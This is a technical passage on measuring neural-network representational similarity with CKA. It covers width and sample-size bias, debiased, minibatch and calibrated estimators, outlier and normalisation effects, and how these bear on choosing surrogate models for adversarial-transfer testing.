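The last row shows the flattened convolutional layer from the previous section, for which even 10,000 photographs are far too few. Lowering the score of unrelated layers to 0.05 takes 19 times as many inputs as units, or about 39,000 photographs for a layer of 2,048 units.

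Layers that do share something also get inflated scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, consider two layers of equal width whose activations mix a shared random part with a private one. They prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true similarity. Let $c$ be the CKA score that unlimited inputs would give. Counting the entries as before gives

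$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{p \cdot 1 + n \cdot c}{p + n}$$

The measured score is a weighted average of 1 and the true value, where the width is the weight on 1 and the number of inputs is the weight on the true value. With 2,048 units and 1,000 photographs, a true value of 0.25 becomes 0.75, and a true value of 0.9 becomes 0.97. The bias is largest for dissimilar networks, and in this example it pushes all the scores into the top third of the scale.

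A difference in width can reverse the ranking of two candidate surrogates. For example, with a target layer of 512 units and 1,000 photographs, a candidate layer of 512 units with a true similarity of 0.25 scores 0.50. A candidate layer of 25,088 units scores higher, at 0.57, even though it is unrelated to the target.

### Why the bias varies between layers

Real activations are not independent normal draws. The units of a trained layer tend to vary together, so a layer of 2,048 units may have far fewer than 2,048 separate patterns of variation. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula that takes this into account. If we keep $X$ fixed and shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each photograph in one network meets a random photograph in the other, the average CKA over all shuffles is exactly

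$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the centred Gram matrix, and PR, the participation ratio, is a soft count of how many patterns matter. Ten equally strong patterns give a ratio of 10, and one overwhelming pattern gives a ratio near 1. Two layers with a ratio of 10 have an average shuffled score of 0.01 at 1,000 inputs, however many units they have. The formula $p/(n+p)$ therefore shows how much width can inflate the score, and the participation ratios show how much the score is inflated for a particular pair of layers.

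Noise raises the participation ratio because it spreads variance over many directions. This probably explains a result in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), where adding random noise to a language model's representations increased their CKA similarity score with the usual estimator.

### The unbiased estimator of HSIC

Song and co-workers' estimator leaves out the diagonal. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the uncentred Gram matrices with zeros on their diagonals, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the totals of row $i$ in $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$. Then

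$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij} + \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)\left(\sum_i b_i\right)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2\sum_i a_i b_i}{n-2}\right]$$

The first term is the usual sum of products, but only over pairs of different photographs. The second multiplies the grand total of one table by the grand total of the other. The third multiplies each photograph's row total in one table by its row total in the other, then adds up the results. The last two terms replace ordinary centring, which would spread the diagonal's influence over the whole table because the row means it subtracts include the diagonal.

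For the four photographs in the previous section, with $s = 3$, the three terms are 80, 53.3 and −80. They add up to 53.3, and dividing by $4 \times 1$ gives 13.3. Using the same estimator in the denominator gives the score of 0.59 reported in that section.

Chun and colleagues explain the correction in terms of repeated inputs. HSIC is an average over independently drawn photographs. The usual estimator also includes cases where the same photograph is drawn twice, which adds an error that shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$. Song's estimator avoids these repeats by using each photograph at most once in every product. The estimator by Lange and co-workers centres the tables and then drops the diagonal. According to Cloos and colleagues, this leaves a smaller error, of order $1/n^2$.

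For unrelated activations, the diagonal supplied the whole numerator. Without it, the numerator averages zero, which means that it must sometimes fall below zero. CKA with this estimator, usually called debiased CKA, ranges from −1 to 1. The four photographs show this clearly, since there are only 24 ways to order the rows of $Y$:

| Orderings of $Y$ | Usual CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 8 orderings, including the correct one | 0.78 | 0.59 |
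| 8 orderings | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 8 orderings | 0.08 | −0.99 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0 |

A small negative score is therefore chance variation around zero and does not mean the networks are opposites. Shi and colleagues prove that the average score over all shuffles is exactly zero and that the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$. This is 0.71 for four photographs and 0.0014 for 1,000, regardless of the networks' widths.

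Debiased CKA still has some bias when the representations are related. CKA divides one estimate by the square root of the product of two others, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. For example, suppose the true value of a quantity in the denominator is 1, and its estimate is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. The estimate is right on average, but one over its square root averages about 1.12 instead of 1. The numerator and denominator are also computed from the same photographs, so their errors are correlated. Chun and colleagues found that the remaining bias was small in their experiments. When there are several independent samples of inputs and units, they advise averaging each HSIC estimate over the samples before dividing.

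### Minibatch CKA

Computing CKA for every pair of layers in two large networks can require more memory than a machine has. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, solved this by processing the inputs in small batches:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{minibatch}} = \frac{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \mathrm{HSIC}_u(K_i,L_i)}{\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \mathrm{HSIC}_u(K_i,K_i)}\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \mathrm{HSIC}_u(L_i,L_i)}}$$

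Here $K_i$ and $L_i$ are the Gram matrices for batch $i$. The tester averages each of the three HSIC values over the $k$ batches before dividing. Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 256 inputs and went through the test set ten times, drawing the batches without replacement each time. They prove that the result converges to the value for the whole dataset treated as a single batch.

The unbiased estimator is essential when CKA is computed in batches. With the usual estimator, $n$ is the batch size, so two unrelated layers of 2,048 independent units would score 0.89 in batches of 256. Averaging over more batches would make this score more precise but would not correct its bias.

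### When some units are missing

Chun and colleagues found a second bias, which lowers the score. It arises when the recorded units are a sample from a larger population, as in neuroscience, where electrodes pick up only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region. Song's estimator corrects for the limited number of inputs but not for the limited number of units. If the units have equal variance, it shrinks the true score by a factor of about

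$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_1-1}{p_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_2-1}{p_2}\right)}}$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the participation ratios of the complete populations. For two perfectly aligned populations with a ratio of 300, recording 200 units from each gives a score of about 0.40 instead of 1.

The researchers checked this on recordings from two monkeys that had looked at thousands of photographs. They split the electrodes in one brain region of one animal into two separate sets, so the true similarity was 1 on average. Both the usual and the debiased scores were well below 1 and depended on the number of electrodes. A new estimator, which also avoids using the same neuron twice in a product, came close to 1 even with few electrodes.

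A tester with access to both networks can avoid this problem by recording every unit in a layer. The problem returns if the tester keeps only a random subset of the channels to save memory.

### Brain recordings with shuffled images

Murphy and colleagues studied how much the first bias matters in practice, starting with matrices of random numbers. They compared a matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Debiased CKA stayed near zero, while the usual score climbed with the number of columns. The formula above predicts that the usual score would rise from 0.07 to 0.71, and that it would approach 1 only if both matrices were very wide.

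They then compared two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain activity in people looking at the same pictures. The functional MRI data covered 720 images and three participants. The magnetoencephalography (MEG) data, which record the brain's magnetic fields, covered 1,854 images and three participants, using 39 sensors at the back of the head. They ran each comparison in three ways: with images and brain responses correctly paired, with the pairs shuffled, and with random numbers in place of the brain data.

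With the usual estimator, the MRI scores were only slightly higher for the correct pairing than for the shuffled pairing, and the MEG scores were the same for both. Most of the apparent similarity therefore did not depend on which picture a person was looking at. Debiased CKA was about zero for shuffled and random data. For the correctly paired MRI data it was slightly positive and reproduced a pattern from earlier research, in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers. For the MEG data it showed no similarity.

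Width matters here because brain regions differ in size. The primary visual cortex had 997 measurement points on average, and one face-selective area had 112, so ranking regions by the usual score would partly rank them by size. Chun and colleagues accept that debiased CKA gives zero for random, unrelated data at any width, because the true value is zero. They object to extending this result to related data, for which the score can still depend on how many neurons the experimenter recorded.

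### Calibrating a score against shuffled inputs

Murphy and colleagues used shuffling as a control. Gröger and colleagues turn it into a correction that works for any similarity measure with a known maximum. The tester computes the score, shuffles the rows of one representation at random, computes the score again, and repeats this at least 200 times. The threshold $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of all these scores, including the original one. The calibrated score is

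$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

After calibration, a perfect match still scores 1, and any raw score that shuffled data often reach becomes 0. In the earlier example with 2,048 units and 1,000 photographs, the raw score was 0.754 and shuffled data averaged 0.672. Using that average as the threshold gives $(0.754-0.672)/(1-0.672) = 0.25$, the true value. The four photographs are too few to show that the two networks have anything in common, because a third of all orderings score as high as the correct one. The calibrated score is therefore 0.

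Shuffling adds little computation because it only rearranges a Gram matrix the tester already has. Gröger and colleagues report that 200 shuffles of linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card. In their simulations, the calibrated scores closely matched debiased CKA.

Calibration can also correct for the number of layers compared, which debiasing alone does not. Testers often compare all pairs of layers in two networks and report the highest score. The highest score expected by chance rises with the number of pairs, and two networks with 128 layers each have 16,384 pairs, so deeper networks look more similar. To correct for this, the tester shuffles the order of one network's inputs, using the same order for all its layers, and records the highest score across all pairs. Repeating this with new shuffles gives a set of highest scores from which the tester sets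 the threshold. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result.

### Which claims of convergence survive

In 2024, Huh and co-workers proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that neural networks become more alike as they become more capable, even when some process images and others text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores rise with model size. But larger models also tend to be wider and deeper, so Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with calibration. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images and took the maximum score over layers. The models' widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number.

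The table below shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability. Mutual nearest neighbours is the share of an input's ten closest neighbours that two networks have in common. Chance agreement on this measure is $10/1023$, or about 1%, at any width.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
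| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKNNA, ten neighbours | 0.87 | 0.87 |

All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance by both CKA and the neighbour measures, but the evidence that CKA rises with capability weakened. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close together but not on the distances between them, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since applied the same calibration to every measure it uses.

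Shi and colleagues dispute the negative part of this conclusion. The threshold for a maximum over layers tends to follow the layers with the highest participation ratios, which may not be the layers that produced the highest real score. If that threshold grows quickly with model size, calibration can reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. When they chose the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They therefore regard convergence in overall geometry as an open question.

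Their argument doesn't easily explain the debiased row of the table. Debiased CKA has a chance average of zero at every pair of layers, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014 at 1,024 inputs. Subtracting such a small threshold should hardly change a trend, yet the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01.

The convergence of neighbours is better supported, but it also depends on the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues discuss another 2026 study, by Koepke and co-workers, in which neighbour agreement fell sharply on much larger sets of inputs unless the number of neighbours grew in proportion. They attribute this at least partly to scale, because the ten nearest neighbours are closer in a larger set, which makes the test finer.

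### What width really changes

Width also changes what networks learn. Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, at many widths and depths on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and used minibatch CKA to compare them. They used the unbiased estimator, so the bias described above cannot explain their findings.

"Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?" reports that wide or deep networks contain long runs of layers with nearly identical representations. The paper calls this pattern block structure, and it comes from a single dominant direction of variation. The same pattern appeared in narrower networks trained on less data. Because that experiment shrank the training set without changing a given network's width, the effect reflects the network's capacity relative to its training data, not the number of columns in the activation matrix.

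Outside these blocks, networks of different widths and depths often had similar representations at corresponding layers. The blocks differed between networks, even between training runs of the same architecture. Among ImageNet networks with similar overall accuracy, wide ones did slightly better on scenes and deep ones did slightly better on consumer goods.

Kornblith and colleagues observed earlier that wider networks resemble one another more, but this result is harder to interpret because the bias also raises scores as width increases. A comparison with shuffled inputs at each width would distinguish real similarity from bias.

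### What to report with a score

To interpret a CKA score, readers need the number of inputs $n$, the width $p$ of each layer, and the score that shuffled inputs give, as well as the estimator and the other settings listed in the previous section. For example, a score of 0.57 for layers of 512 and 25,088 units on 1,000 photographs is no higher than unrelated random activations would get with the usual estimator, but it is about 400 standard deviations above chance with the debiased one. Readers need the same details to interpret the scores of 0.32 to 0.57 that the study behind the surrogate proposal found for image networks.

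A tester who ranks candidates should use debiased CKA or calibrate each candidate separately, because a single threshold would still favour wider candidates. If the tester picks the best layer for each candidate, the shuffled baseline must repeat that selection on the shuffled data.

The shuffling must also account for any grouping in the inputs. Frames from one video, or words from one sentence, resemble one another, so 75,000 words from 3,000 sentences provide less evidence than 75,000 independent words would. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles in such cases, for example moving whole groups together to preserve the resemblance within each group.

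## How test inputs, outliers and normalisation change the score

Debiasing and a large set of probe inputs remove most of the error due to chance. The score can still depend on a few unusual photographs, a single very active unit, or how the tester rescaled the activations. A tester needs to know which of these effects come from real differences between the networks.

### Large directions count most

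In the eigenvalue formula for linear CKA, a pattern of variation that two layers share contributes the product of its variances in the two layers, so its weight grows with the square of its variance. Suppose each layer has one pattern with a variance of 100 and a hundred patterns with a variance of 1. The large pattern holds half of the total variance but supplies 10,000 of the 10,100 in the denominator. The layers score 0.99 if they share only the large pattern and 0.01 if they share only the small ones.

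In the extreme case, CKA becomes the squared cosine between the two networks' first principal components, their strongest patterns of variation (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*). Debiasing does not change this. In brain recordings, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found that debiased CKA overstated the similarity of a higher visual area relative to early visual cortex, and attributed this to a few dominant components. The effect was limited, as the scores still had a correlation of 0.91 with those from another measure.

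The variance of a pattern doesn't show how much the pattern matters to a network, because the next layer may give it very small weights. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong, irrelevant noise to a copy of a representation lowers the usual CKA between copy and original to at most about $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions the original occupies and $n$ is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that limit is about 0.1.

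A simple check is to remove the first principal component from each network's activations, recompute the score and report both values. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) goes further and removes differences in scale, duplicated units and redundant units before computing CKA. This discards the scale information that Kornblith and colleagues wanted to keep, so it suits a tester who cares about what later layers could compute.

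### What one outlier does

A single photograph can create a dominant direction in a representation. Let $X$ be a centred representation with Gram matrix $K$, and suppose that in a copy of $X$, the row for one photograph, row $i$, is moved a distance $c$ in some direction. When $c$ is large, this displacement outweighs the rest of the data, and the copy's centred Gram matrix is approximately $c^2hh^\top$, where $h$ has $1-1/n$ in position $i$ and $-1/n$ everywhere else.

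Multiplying this table entry by entry with $K$ and adding the products gives $c^2h^\top Kh$, which equals $c^2K_{ii}$ because $K$ is already centred. The Frobenius norm of $c^2hh^\top$ is $c^2(1-1/n)$. The $c^2$ cancels, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} \to \frac{K_{ii}}{(1-1/n)\,\lVert K\rVert_F}$$

For 1,000 points spread evenly in all directions in 100 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each, $K_{ii}$ is about 100 and $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is about 10,500. The limit of CKA is therefore about 0.01, even though 999 of the 1,000 rows are the same in both representations.

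This happens only when the outlier is very far away. The table gives approximate scores for the same 1,000 points when the row moves at right angles to its original position. Distances are multiples of a typical point's distance from the centre.

| Distance moved | Usual CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Debiasing makes the score fall less because it leaves out the moved point's similarity to itself, which grows with $c^2$. It still includes the point's similarities to the other points, which grow with $c$.

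Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove a general version in which any subset of the inputs moves together. If a share $\rho$ of the inputs stays in place, the limit is

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar x_S\rVert^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X}$$

Here $\bar x_S$ is the average row of the inputs that stay, and PR is the participation ratio from the previous section. Centring cannot undo such a move, because it subtracts the same vector from every row.

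One test used 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. All distances within each cube stayed the same, but linear CKA between the original and shifted points fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 as the cubes move further apart. A second test used activations from the last layer before the output of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and shifted those for all images of one class in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA dropped almost to 0, although the same linear classifier could sort both the original and the altered activations with over 90% accuracy.

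CKA alone cannot show whether a low score reflects a real difference between the networks. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of the move, the network's outputs do not change and the low score is an artefact, but if the next layer uses that direction, the difference is real. The tester can look for rows much longer than the rest and recompute the score without them.

### Setting CKA to a chosen value

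Davari and colleagues also trained networks to have whatever CKA scores they wanted. They started with a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 85.9% accurate and continued training it to match a target heatmap of CKA scores between its own layers while keeping its original outputs.

| Target heatmap | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% | 85.5% |
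| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% | 84.3% |

The researchers also produced CKA heatmaps shaped roughly like a Christmas tree and a goblin, using networks with accuracies of 85.3% or more. The training procedure did not specify how the activations should change. In the network with similar layers, training moved part of one class far away from all the other activations, much as in the theorem.

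These results show that CKA scores can change without a corresponding change in accuracy. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary training, and the researchers say that many applications may never encounter the transformations they studied. They advise the most caution when the training procedure is unknown, such as with downloaded pre-trained models. Many candidate surrogates are models of this kind. The experiment measured accuracy on ordinary images but didn't test whether the altered networks remained vulnerable to the same attacks, which matters for security testing.

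Davari and colleagues recommend using several similarity measures and plotting the activations. A group of points far from the rest is easy to spot in a plot of the first two principal components.

### Dominant images and block structure

Outliers also occur naturally. Large networks can show block structure, which means long runs of nearly identical layers. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) traced the dominant direction behind this structure, the first principal component, to a small group of images. These images had projections onto the component that were orders of magnitude larger than the median.

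The dominant images in a run looked alike. In one training run of a 164-layer ResNet they had blue backgrounds, and in another they had white ones. A plain blue picture activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did, while a plain white picture had a much weaker effect. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images removed the blocks in all three runs examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

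Two networks with the same design and training data can get a low CKA score because one responds strongly to blue backgrounds and the other to white ones, even if they treat most images alike. The difference is real, but the score can mislead because a few images receive so much weight. A tester can therefore report the score both with all images and without those that dominate in either network.

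Another remedy is to add a penalty during training, which Nguyen and colleagues applied whenever the first principal component accounted for more than 20% of a layer's variance. The blocks disappeared, and networks from different training runs became more similar. Accuracy did not fall, and on CIFAR-100 a 224-layer network improved from 74.0% to 75.2%. This helps when building surrogates, but not when choosing among finished models.

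### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in a network's early layers, whether or not the network has learned anything. Davari and colleagues compared a classifier trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. The three networks' early layers had high CKA scores with one another, although their filters looked completely different.

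Suppose the four photographs from earlier differ mainly in brightness, so that their pixels alone separate day from night. Two networks each have a day-and-night unit that responds three times as strongly as their other unit. The other unit separates animals from vehicles in the first network, and close-ups (the panda and the bus) from distant shots in the second. CKA is 0.99, almost entirely because both networks pass on the brightness of the picture.

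Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, remove this shared part by regression. Let $K_0$ be the Gram matrix of the raw inputs. For each network, they subtract the multiple of $K_0$ that leaves the smallest remainder:

$$\tilde K = K - \hat\alpha K_0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K_0, K\rangle}{\langle K_0, K_0\rangle}$$

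The angle brackets mean multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding the products. The matrix left after the subtraction can have negative eigenvalues, which a Gram matrix cannot have, so the method removes them and rescales before computing CKA. In the example with four photographs, the subtraction removes the difference between day and night from both networks, and the score falls from 0.99 to 0.

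Cui and colleagues compared the first layers of two ResNets whose weights they had scrambled with heavy noise. CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. After the correction, the noisy pair scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair 0.72, as one would expect. They used only 20 images, so small-sample bias may have contributed to the raw scores.

Larger tests support the correction mainly for early layers and for comparisons across datasets. In the third and fourth of eight blocks, plain CKA distinguished none of 50 pairs of trained networks from random pairs, while corrected CKA distinguished all 50. Neither version worked in deeper blocks. The researchers also fine-tuned separate copies of a language model on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, expecting the model to change most for the languages least like English, its main training language.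 The rank correlation between plain CKA and language similarity was −0.23, which is the wrong sign, and the correction raised it to 0.72.

When comparing what networks have learned, similarity that comes from the inputs is an artefact. Cui and colleagues expect plain and corrected CKA to lead to similar conclusions when all the networks are compared on one dataset, so the correction may change little for surrogates compared on a single set of photographs. In a test of whether CKA tracks differences in accuracy on corrupted images, the correction raised the average rank correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

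### Choosing the probe inputs

A ranking of surrogates is useful only if it does not depend too much on which images the tester chose. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured how much similarity scores depend on the dataset, using 64 vision models and 23 image datasets. They computed linear CKA for every pair of models on each dataset, then correlated the scores from one dataset with those from another. The average correlation was 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12. On average, the scores from one dataset therefore explain a little more than half of the variance in the scores from another.

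Pairs of models with very high or very low average similarity kept their scores from one dataset to the next, while pairs in the middle varied the most. The scores in the study behind the surrogate proposal, 0.32 to 0.57, lie in this middle range and may therefore change with the dataset. Consistency also depended on how the models were trained, but little on their architecture. Similarities were most consistent for models trained on images without labels and least consistent for ordinary classifiers, particularly between classifiers and models trained on images and captions.

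The score also depends on the kind of image. Similarities measured on one collection of everyday objects held up well on others, but poorly on medical images and photographs of aircraft. Such changes usually reflect real differences between the networks, because two networks can represent dogs similarly and tissue samples differently. The tester should take probes from the kind of data on which the target will face attacks, and check whether the ranking holds on a second dataset. Ciernik and colleagues found that a varied sample of 10,000 images is enough to estimate linear CKA for a collection the size of ImageNet.

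Small changes to the test images seem to affect CKA heatmaps less than large ones do. In Nguyen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, block structure persisted with corrupted CIFAR-10 images and with CIFAR-100 images, but the heatmaps looked very different with microscope images of tissue.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares a language model's activations on clean and altered text. An alteration can change how the model splits the text into tokens, so the same row may describe different words in the two versions. Part of the fall in CKA is then an artefact of mismatched rows. Averaging the token activations in each sentence into one row avoids this but loses detail within the sentence.

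A similarity score is meant for choosing surrogates before running any attacks. Adversarial examples are relevant probes, since the surrogate will be used to make them, but a tester would need to generate some before choosing the surrogate.

### Normalisation and pooling

Batch normalisation, a standard step in image classifiers, can change CKA because it rescales each unit separately. It subtracts each unit's average over a set of images, divides by the unit's standard deviation, multiplies by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. Without the learned factor, it would turn the stretched representation $Y$ from the earlier example back into $X$, raising the score from 0.78 to 1. The score can therefore depend on whether the tester records activations before or after this step.

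Murphy and colleagues point out that batch normalisation changes how a network behaves, so it is unclear whether a similarity measure should ignore it. Small differences in scale hardly change the score. *POUR* (2025) proves that if the units' scaling factors differ by about $\epsilon$, CKA changes by at most the order of $\epsilon$. Stretching one of the two units in the example by 10% lowers the score only to 0.996. For larger differences, a tester's best option is to record every network at the same point relative to normalisation, with the fixed averages the network uses after training. Without those fixed averages, a photograph's activations depend on which other photographs are in the batch.

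Layer normalisation, common in language models, rescales each row instead of each column. It gives every row the same length before applying its learned factors. Testers can do something similar by dividing each row by its length, as Shi and colleagues do. In the outlier example, this keeps CKA at about 0.998 however far the row moves. But it also discards any real information in the lengths, and it doesn't remove every kind of dominance. Nguyen and colleagues found that the rows for dominant images also point in similar directions, so they still form a distinct group after this scaling.

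Pooling averages each channel over its grid, which discards information about position that flattening keeps. If one network detects where a panda is and the other detects only that there is one, flattening shows a difference that pooling hides. If both detect where the panda is but their grids are slightly shifted, flattening can make the networks look less similar than they are. Reporting both scores shows how much the measured similarity depends on position.

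### Very large activations in language models

Some language models have a few activations that are enormous compared with the rest. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a common definition of these "massive activations" as those above 100 in magnitude and at least 1,000 times the median. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of the models with very large activations, one or two principal components explain 50% to 90% of the variance.

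Outliers also occur in predictable places. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found them in fixed units, mostly on the first token of a text and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. Outliers on the same tokens can make unrelated models look identical. Suppose two models have 4,000 units each and their activations have nothing in common, except that one unit in each model reaches 1,000 on the first token of every sentence. On 50 sentences of 20 tokens, CKA is above 0.999 with either estimator.

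Researchers have dealt with outlier units by removing them. *How Perturbations Propagate* drops the five units with the highest variance. *LastOPD* (2026) recomputes its heatmap without the most active 1% of units. In its five language models, the most active unit had an average activation 32 to 83 times that of the median unit.

These units seem to have a function, so removing them isn't neutral. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small language models a separate channel for their answers, to test whether the outliers would go away. The outliers reappeared in the new channel, which the paper takes as evidence that they have a function. They can also reveal a common origin. In *LastOPD*, two models of the same lineage shared 93% of their most active units. A score that includes these units may therefore detect a real relationship while revealing little about how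 the models represent most words. Here too, the tester should compute the score with and without these units, and leave out the first token of each text in the second version.

### Kernel bandwidth and the scale of distances

An RBF kernel limits the influence of a single outlier because the outlier's similarity to every other point falls to 0. When the bandwidth $\sigma$ is very large, however, the kernel is nearly linear in squared distance, and the score approaches linear CKA.

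In Davari and colleagues' test with two cubes, RBF CKA fell as linear CKA did when the bandwidth $\sigma$ was the median distance or half of it. At 0.2 times the median, RBF CKA did not change, because each point's close neighbours had moved with it. But a small bandwidth matched layers less reliably in Kornblith and colleagues' test. Changing $\sigma$ changes which kind of similarity the score describes, so neither value is an error. The tester should fix $\sigma$ as a fraction of the median distance before looking at any scores.

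The scale of distances matters even if two networks agree completely about which inputs are closer together. Shi and colleagues prove that CKA depends on two things: how one network's distances rise as the other's rise, and how much they scatter around that trend. When both effects are small,

$$1-\mathrm{CKA} \approx \left[1-\mathrm{CKA}(D,\phi(D))\right] + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{2\varsigma^2}$$

Here $D$ is the first network's table of squared distances, and $\phi$ is the increasing function that best converts it into the second network's table. The scatter around that function has variance $\sigma_R^2$, and $\varsigma$ measures the overall spread of the converted distances. The first term can be large even with no scatter. Suppose the second network keeps the order of all distances but squeezes them until they are nearly equal. Every photograph still has the same nearest neighbours in both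 networks, but usual CKA falls to about $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X/(n-1)}$, which is 0.10 for a participation ratio of 10 and 1,000 inputs.

Different training objectives can produce this effect. Shi and colleagues analyse a simplified model of contrastive learning, in which a network learns to place related inputs close together. Two learners with different contrastive objectives end up with the same order of distances, but their CKA stays below 1 however much data they have. Their geometries differ, but the same inputs are most alike in both. Rescaling distances without changing their order does not affect nearest-neighbour overlap, so a low CKA score with high overlap suggests that two networks may differ mainly in the scale of their distances.

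## Whether similar representations mean similar behaviour

Choosing surrogates by CKA assumes that networks with similar activations behave alike and that networks with dissimilar activations behave differently. Both assumptions have counterexamples, so the useful question is how often they hold for networks that people train in practice.

### Measuring the similarity of outputs

Functional similarity, the similarity of outputs, also has several measures. The crudest is the difference in accuracy. Two classifiers that each label 90% of pictures correctly may agree on every picture or on only 80% of them, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. The agreement rate, which is the share of inputs that get the same label from both networks, captures this difference. The Jensen-Shannon divergence also takes the networks' confidence into account. For one input with output probabilities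 $o$ and $o'$, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(o,o') = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(o\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(o'\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(o+o')$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(o\,\|\,m) = \sum_c o_c\log_2(o_c/m_c)$. It runs from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for outputs with nothing in common. If one network gives "panda" 51% and "gibbon" 49%, and another gives them 99% and 1%, the labels agree but the divergence is 0.27.

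All these measures depend on which inputs are used. Two classifiers can agree on every ordinary photograph but disagree on altered ones, which are what a security test uses.

Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that two networks with the same outputs may have very different representations. They add that if the outputs differ, the representations must also differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the difference.

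### Different representations, same function

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show this with the same cancellation as in Raghu and co-workers' argument about invertible maps, but apply it to attacked inputs. Let a network compute $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the representation of the input and $w$ holds the weights of the final layer, called the readout. Now build a second network with an invertible matrix $Q$:

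$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w$$

For every input $x$ and every perturbation $\delta$,

$$\tilde f(x+\delta) = w^\top Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x+\delta) = w\cdot\phi(x+\delta) = f(x+\delta)$$

The two networks give the same output for every possible picture, including adversarial ones, and their input gradients are the same. An attack made on one therefore does the same damage to the other, so each is a perfect surrogate for the other.

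Their CKA score can nevertheless be low. Suppose the first representation has $p$ uncorrelated units of equal variance, and $Q^{-1}$ multiplies one of them by $s$. The stretching calculation from earlier, extended from two units to $p$, gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{s^2+p-1}{\sqrt{p\,(s^4+p-1)}} \;\to\; \frac{1}{\sqrt p}$$

as $s$ grows. With 100 units, the score is 0.80 at $s=3$ and 0.20 at $s=10$, and it approaches 0.1. More probe inputs or a better estimator would not help, because this is the true value of CKA. If the units have unequal variances, stretching a weak one can push the score even lower.

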